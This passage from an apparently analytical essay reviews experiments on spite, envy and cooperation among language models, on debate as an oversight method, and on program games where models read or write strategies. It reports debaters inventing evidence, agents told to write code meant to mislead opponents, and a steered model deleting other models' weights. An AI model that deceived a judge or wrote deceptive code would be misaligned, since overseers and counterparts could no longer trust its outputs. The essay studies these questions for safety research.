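Debaters with exactly opposed interests can't gain by colluding, but they may not help the judge either. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a purely competitive debate has an equilibrium in which the debaters' messages contain no information about the answer. Neither debater gains by being informative when the judge ignores them both, and the judge has no reason to listen to uninformative messages. This is a worst case, and other researchers have found competitive debates that do help the judge.

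In experiments by Chen and colleagues, pairs of language models debated whether another model's answer contained a mistake. In competitive debate, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower than their better model did alone, on a 100-point scale that gives extra weight to finding mistakes. Debaters often invented evidence or made overconfident claims. When asked instead to add missing evidence and accept each other's correct points, the pairs scored higher on average than the better model alone.

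In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage on expert-level questions. Their models could change their answers and worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed. A weaker judge model then chose correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they don't claim that either method is safe with dishonest models. The case for exact opposition is strongest when a developer cannot make that assumption.

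Training systems to win zero-sum debates could also make them more spiteful elsewhere. Macé and colleagues would remove zero-sum games from training where possible, but make an exception for safety methods that need them, such as debate. A developer who uses debate to prevent collusion may therefore have to check that the training hasn't made the systems more spiteful in other work.

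## What experiments show about spite and readable strategies in AI systems

The three views disagree partly about how spiteful AI systems are and how reliably they can read one another's strategies. In September 2023, Macé and colleagues still listed concrete tests for spite as future work. Researchers have since tested language models for envy, generosity and costly punishment. In separate experiments, models have read and written strategies for program games.

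### Giving up points to hold back a rival

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models from eight developers, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model chose among four options that gave points to itself and to another model. The options came in three versions. The table lists the chooser's points first and the other model's second. The brackets give the spite weights at which each option is best, calculated from the points.

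| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 7 (below 0.20) | 5, 7 (below 0.17) | 5, 9 (below 0.13) |
| **B** | 4, 2 (0.20 to 1) | 4, 1 (0.17 to 0.67) | 4, 1 (0.13 to 1) |
| **C** | 1, −1 (only tied, at 1) | 2, −2 (0.67 to 0.75) | 1, −2 (1 to 2) |
| **D** | −3, −5 (above 1) | −1, −6 (above 0.75) | −3, −4 (above 2) |

In version 1, for example, a chooser that moves from A to B loses 1 point and takes 5 from the other model, which is worthwhile at any weight above 0.2. Moving from B to C means losing 3 more points to take another 3, which requires a weight of 1.

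In each conversation, the model first picked an option. It was then told whether it was ahead or behind and by how much, and could change its choice. Finally, it was told which option the other model had supposedly picked, and could change its choice again. With 56 pairings, four standings and four choices by the other model, each version produced 896 conversations.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B at every step in version 1 and kept choosing it in version 2. If a constant spite weight explains this, the weight lies between 0.2 and 0.67. But B is also the natural choice for a model that only avoids finishing behind, because A is the only option that leaves it behind. Mistral Small also reliably chose B. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call it cooperative, but suggest that Claude's ethical explanations for the same choice may hide a competitive motive.

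Llama 4 Maverick was the most hostile. In version 2 it moved from moderate options to ones that made its opponent lose many points, even though it lost points too. Only C and D make the opponent lose points, and choosing either of them over B requires a weight of at least two thirds. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted their choices to their opponent's, and Grok 3 mini mostly pursued its own points.

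In one conversation, a Qwen model switched from A to C after its opponent made an aggressive move. It gave up 4 points to take 8 from its opponent, although with B it could have taken 5 by giving up only 1.

### Why these scores are not spite weights

Ramamoorthy and colleagues summarise the choices in three scores from 0 to 1. The first, labelled "self-first", actually measures how many of its own available points the model gave up. The second measures its lead over the other model, and the third measures how far it reduced the other model's points. Always choosing B in version 1 gives scores of 0.125, 1 and 0.42.

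The lead score is 1 for B, C and D, so a model that gave up 1 point scores the same as one that gave up 8. The individual choices would show much more about a model's spite weight than the averages do. For example, a model that chose A seven times in twelve and D five times in twelve would also score 0.42 for pushing down its rival, but none of its choices would fit a weight between 0.2 and 1.

Some models may not have a stable weight. DeepSeek-V3 always chose B in version 1, which fits a weight of at most 1. In one version 3 conversation it chose D, which is best only at weights above 2. It explained that D would leave its rival just one point ahead, but by its own figures, −3 for itself and −4 for the rival, DeepSeek-V3 would have been one point ahead. It also wrote that it wanted to show it would not let the rival exploit cooperative choices. Confusion and retaliation explain this choice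 better than a constant wish to harm.

The prompt may also have produced much of the behaviour. It described a 100-point evaluation alongside another model, and the model learned in the next message whether it was leading or trailing. A model that read the task as a ranked contest would look spiteful just by trying to win. Claude defended its small lead as "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to offer the same options without mentioning an evaluation or who is ahead, and tell the model that nobody will compare the totals.

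Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models four psychological questionnaires about envy. On one of them, GPT-5-mini's average ratings ranged from 6.27 to 6.73 out of 7, depending on the rival. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that it would look for a rival's weaknesses to exploit. But neither model was among the most hostile players in the point game. The envious wording came from the questionnaires themselves. For example, Gemini had to rate a statement that it found GPT-5-mini's greater intelligence hard to bear. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may give socially desirable answers or describe emotions they don't have.

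### Other tests of harm and generosity

Economists test people for spite with money-burning games, in which players pay to destroy someone else's earnings. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), each participant received 40 pence to spend on cutting other people's bonuses, which were worth up to £1. The instructions made clear that nobody would gain money from this. If each penny spent destroys $k$ pence, a person who burns money for its own sake has a spite weight above $1/k$, so changing $k$ would narrow down the weight. The design aimed to capture resentment of undeserved money rather than general spite, because the targets had earned their bonuses by looking up a language model's answers.

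*Outraged AI* (2025) gave language models a similar choice. A dictator divides 30 points with a receiver while a language model observes. The model has 10 points of its own and can give up a number set by the trial, from 0 to 9, to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. Giving up 9 points to destroy 27 requires a spite weight above one third. But a model that does this may be punishing an unfair division, as people do when they reject greedy demands in the ultimatum game. Giving up points to destroy the earnings of a dictator who had divided the points equally would be better evidence of spite.

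Giving a model the chance to harm another at no loss to itself is a more sensitive test of spite, since any positive spite weight makes the harm worthwhile. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that models given a choice between doing nothing and deleting another model's weights, the numbers that make up its network, chose deletion in 0% of cases. This doesn't prove that their spite weight is zero, because training may stop a model from destroying things even if it would otherwise prefer to.

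When the experimenters altered the model's internal activity in a direction associated with pain, it deleted the other model's weights in 58% of cases, compared with 21% for a random direction. The rate at which it deleted its own weights also rose from 5% to 75%, so the change seems to have made it more destructive in general rather than more spiteful.

Saponara and colleagues also gave the social value orientation test described earlier, in which people divide points between themselves and another person, to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, with their reasoning modes switched off. Every model's average score was between 8° and 37°, the range of the most common human scores. Anyone with a constant positive spite weight would score about −8° or −16°, so none of the models appears consistently spiteful.

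The scores were not stable, however. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted what a human participant would choose. Listing the options in reverse order also changed the scores. The scores did not predict how the models played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take 75% of a growing pot or pass it on. When Saponara and colleagues told the models to act on a particular person's answers, the models generally took the pot less often if those answers were more prosocial. The instructions seem to matter more than any fixed preference, which supports the view that the setting determines how opposed AI systems are.

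Some methods cannot detect spite. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight a model gives to its partner's payoff, but allows only values from 0 to 1, so a spiteful model would look selfish. The method also estimates a taste for inequality, which can make a player want its partner to have less, but only when the player is ahead. A player who likes inequality and is behind wants its partner to have more.

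### Predicting what a program will do

In a program game, each player must work out what the other's code does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability on 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all of the first ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

The experimenters removed comments from the code so that models could not rely on them. They also made a second version without informative class names and a third that replaced every name with meaningless text. The table shows the accuracy of four models. All except o4-mini, a reasoning model, were told to reason step by step.

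| | Original names | No class names | No meaningful names |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Without step-by-step reasoning, Mistral Small's accuracy on the original names was only 40.2%. The small drop in the last column suggests that the models followed the logic of the programs and didn't just recognise famous strategies by name. The models were significantly less accurate on strategies that use randomness, which matters because a program that defects rarely and at random is the hardest to deter.

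Much newer models now exist, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do. They also don't measure how often a reader catches a disguised defection, because accuracy counts missed defections and false alarms together. An accuracy of 88% means about 29 errors in 239 predictions. If 120 of the strategies sometimes defect, the model would have caught between 76% of them (if every error was a missed defection) and all of them (if every error was a false alarm). In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a detection rate of 76% supports cooperation up to a spite weight of about 0.46, and perfect detection supports it at any weight below 1.

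The test also used ordinary strategies that were not written to fool a language model. A strategy that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh counts as cooperative, as does one that defects only against a particular opponent. A spiteful player in a program game would have good reason to write such programs.

### Models that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the language model Kimi K2 write programs. In each of ten runs, two agents submitted programs over ten rounds. Each pair of programs could read each other's code before playing ten moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before writing a new program, an agent could study its opponent's previous one and the results so far.

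Each agent had one of three goals. Selfish agents maximised their own score. Cooperative agents did the same but avoided deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and deceptive agents were told to mislead the opponent when this helped. The agents also played the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent collects a coin of that player's colour.

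Agents of every type generally scored highest when their opponent was cooperative. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones only moderately, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs' tactics. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents the most, and they were the only type that often wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead.

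The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents replaced their code-reading routines with simple rules that respond to the opponent's past moves, such as tit for tat. Repeated play can support cooperation without readable code, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from reading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if agents with above-average scores became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over. None of the agents aimed to lower the opponent's score for its own sake, so the deceptive ones were not spiteful.

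### Strategies in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced programs with short written descriptions. A dictator receives 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. The dictator's description states when it shares, which can depend on the recipient's description. A language model reads both descriptions and applies the dictator's rule.

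The value of receiving $v$ units is $\ln(1+v)$, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing gives each side a value of 3.43, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. A dictator who shares therefore gives up 0.68, and the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much.

Nine strategies met in every combination, including with copies of themselves, and each played both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions.

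| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | If the recipient cooperates, but not with everyone | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | If the recipient returns cooperation | 56.30 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | If the recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
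| **Universalizability** | If copies of the recipient would cooperate with each other | 55.62 |
| **Intelligence** | If the recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | Always | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Never | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. It gained 0.68 each time it took everything instead of sharing, but lost 3.43 each time another strategy did not share with it.

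Two copies of Mirror create the same circularity as two FairBots, and both sharing and taking are consistent with Mirror's rule. FairBot's cooperation depends on Löb's theorem, but here the language model simply chose to share.

Some cooperative players still came into conflict even though their strategies were readable. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, because Generous shares with everyone and so supports selfish players too. Chivalry takes from anyone who would exploit Generous. The two strategies therefore take from each other, and each ends up 2.76 worse off than if both had shared. This resembles the clash between two AI systems that punish unfairness but define it differently.

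GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 made the same 81 decisions and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. All the disagreements concerned subtle classifications, such as whether a strategy counts as supporting the selfish. The agreement of about 97% doesn't show how often the judge would detect deception, because nobody had written a description to deceive it. The game also guarantees that players follow their descriptions, whereas an AI system may not follow the strategy it describes.

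### An earlier tournament with real code

Conditional cooperation did much worse in a 2013 tournament where people submitted programs that could read each other's code before playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Glass, analysing other programs worked so badly that the top three entries were ones that ignored the opponent's code and played at random.

Chance affected that ranking because each pair of the 21 programs met only once. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner came third on average, behind two programs that almost always defected. One of them waited nine seconds before defecting. Its human programmer hoped that an opponent that simulated it more than once would exceed the ten-second limit and score 0 instead of 1. The delay earned the program no points but lowered a rival's total, a kind of harm that rankings encourage.

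The 2013 programs had to analyse or run unfamiliar code with the tools available to a short script. Glass points out that a program could now send its opponent's code to an AI system and act on the summary. The success of conditional cooperators in 2026 suggests that this might work, at least when the strategies are short and honestly written.

### Noticing hostile motives

A language model may follow an opponent's rules correctly and still overlook the motive behind them. Wu and Shi studied this with stories about whistleblowers in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026). In one story, a doctor finds out that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. Four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, rated the doctor's wish to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did on a six-point scale.

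In a similar story about an insurance company, people who explained the whistleblower's behaviour in their own words mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers. The model Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a wish in at most 1%. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying the whistleblower had a grudge, that figure rose to between 55% and 93%. They also found no sign that the model's internal activity registered more malice than its answers reported.

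Stories about whistleblowers are very different from strategic code, but the results suggest that a language model may miss spite when a strategy contains no reason to suspect it. A spiteful player would probably leave such reasons out.

### Spite in a program game

No published experiment appears to have varied the players' spite in a program game. Glass comes closest, but it varies how much the strategies' authors care about total welfare, from not at all to exclusively, rather than how spiteful they are. One of its calculations can still show what spite would do.

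Suppose sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by $\delta = 0.68$ and raises the recipient's by $g = 3.43$. If both players have a spite weight of $\alpha$, sharing lowers a player's utility by $\delta + \alpha g$, because the player also dislikes the other's gain. The other player's sharing raises it by $g + \alpha\delta$. Spite therefore has the same effect on the game as making sharing less valuable, apart from the overall scale of the utilities.

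Glass made sharing less valuable and calculated which mixtures of strategies would persist if higher-scoring ones became more common. Converting the results into spite weights gives the following shares for Selfish when all nine strategies start in equal numbers.

| Value of sharing to each side, as a fraction of taking everything | Equivalent spite weight of both players | Share of Selfish |
|---|---|---|
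| **0.55** | 0.74 | Below 0.1% |
| **0.51** | 0.94 | 9% |
| **0.50** | 1 | 25% |

At a fraction of 0.50, sharing splits the same total that taking gives to one player, so the players' interests are exactly opposed. Cooperation collapses only close to that point, which is consistent with the optimistic view. But the calculation keeps all 81 of the judge's decisions fixed and assumes that spiteful authors would write the same honest descriptions. It leaves out the reading mistakes that the pessimistic view depends on.

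If a player could secretly switch to taking, and the other detected this with probability $d$, sharing would remain stable only if

$$d \ge \frac{\delta + \alpha g}{g + \alpha\delta}.$$

To cooperate in Glass's game, selfish players would have to detect only 20% of switches, compared with 50% in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The figure for Glass's game rises to 63% with spite weights of 0.5 and to 93% with weights of 0.9. Cooperation was therefore easy for selfish players in this game, and its results are little evidence about very spiteful ones.

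A direct experiment could model spite by subtracting a stated share of the opponent's payoff from each player's own, then compare readable code with hidden code for several sizes of that share. Researchers could also try to make models spiteful by changing their internal activity. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change of this kind that makes a model more generous or more selfish in several economic games, but it did not test spite.

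The experiment would also need programs written to deceive the reader, and it would need more of them for more spiteful players. Selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma need a reader that catches at least half of disguised defectors. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the reader to catch five out of five. Players with spite weights of 0.5 need a reader that catches at least 78%, which would require 13 out of 13, and players with weights of 0.9 need at least 96%, which would require 74 out of 74.
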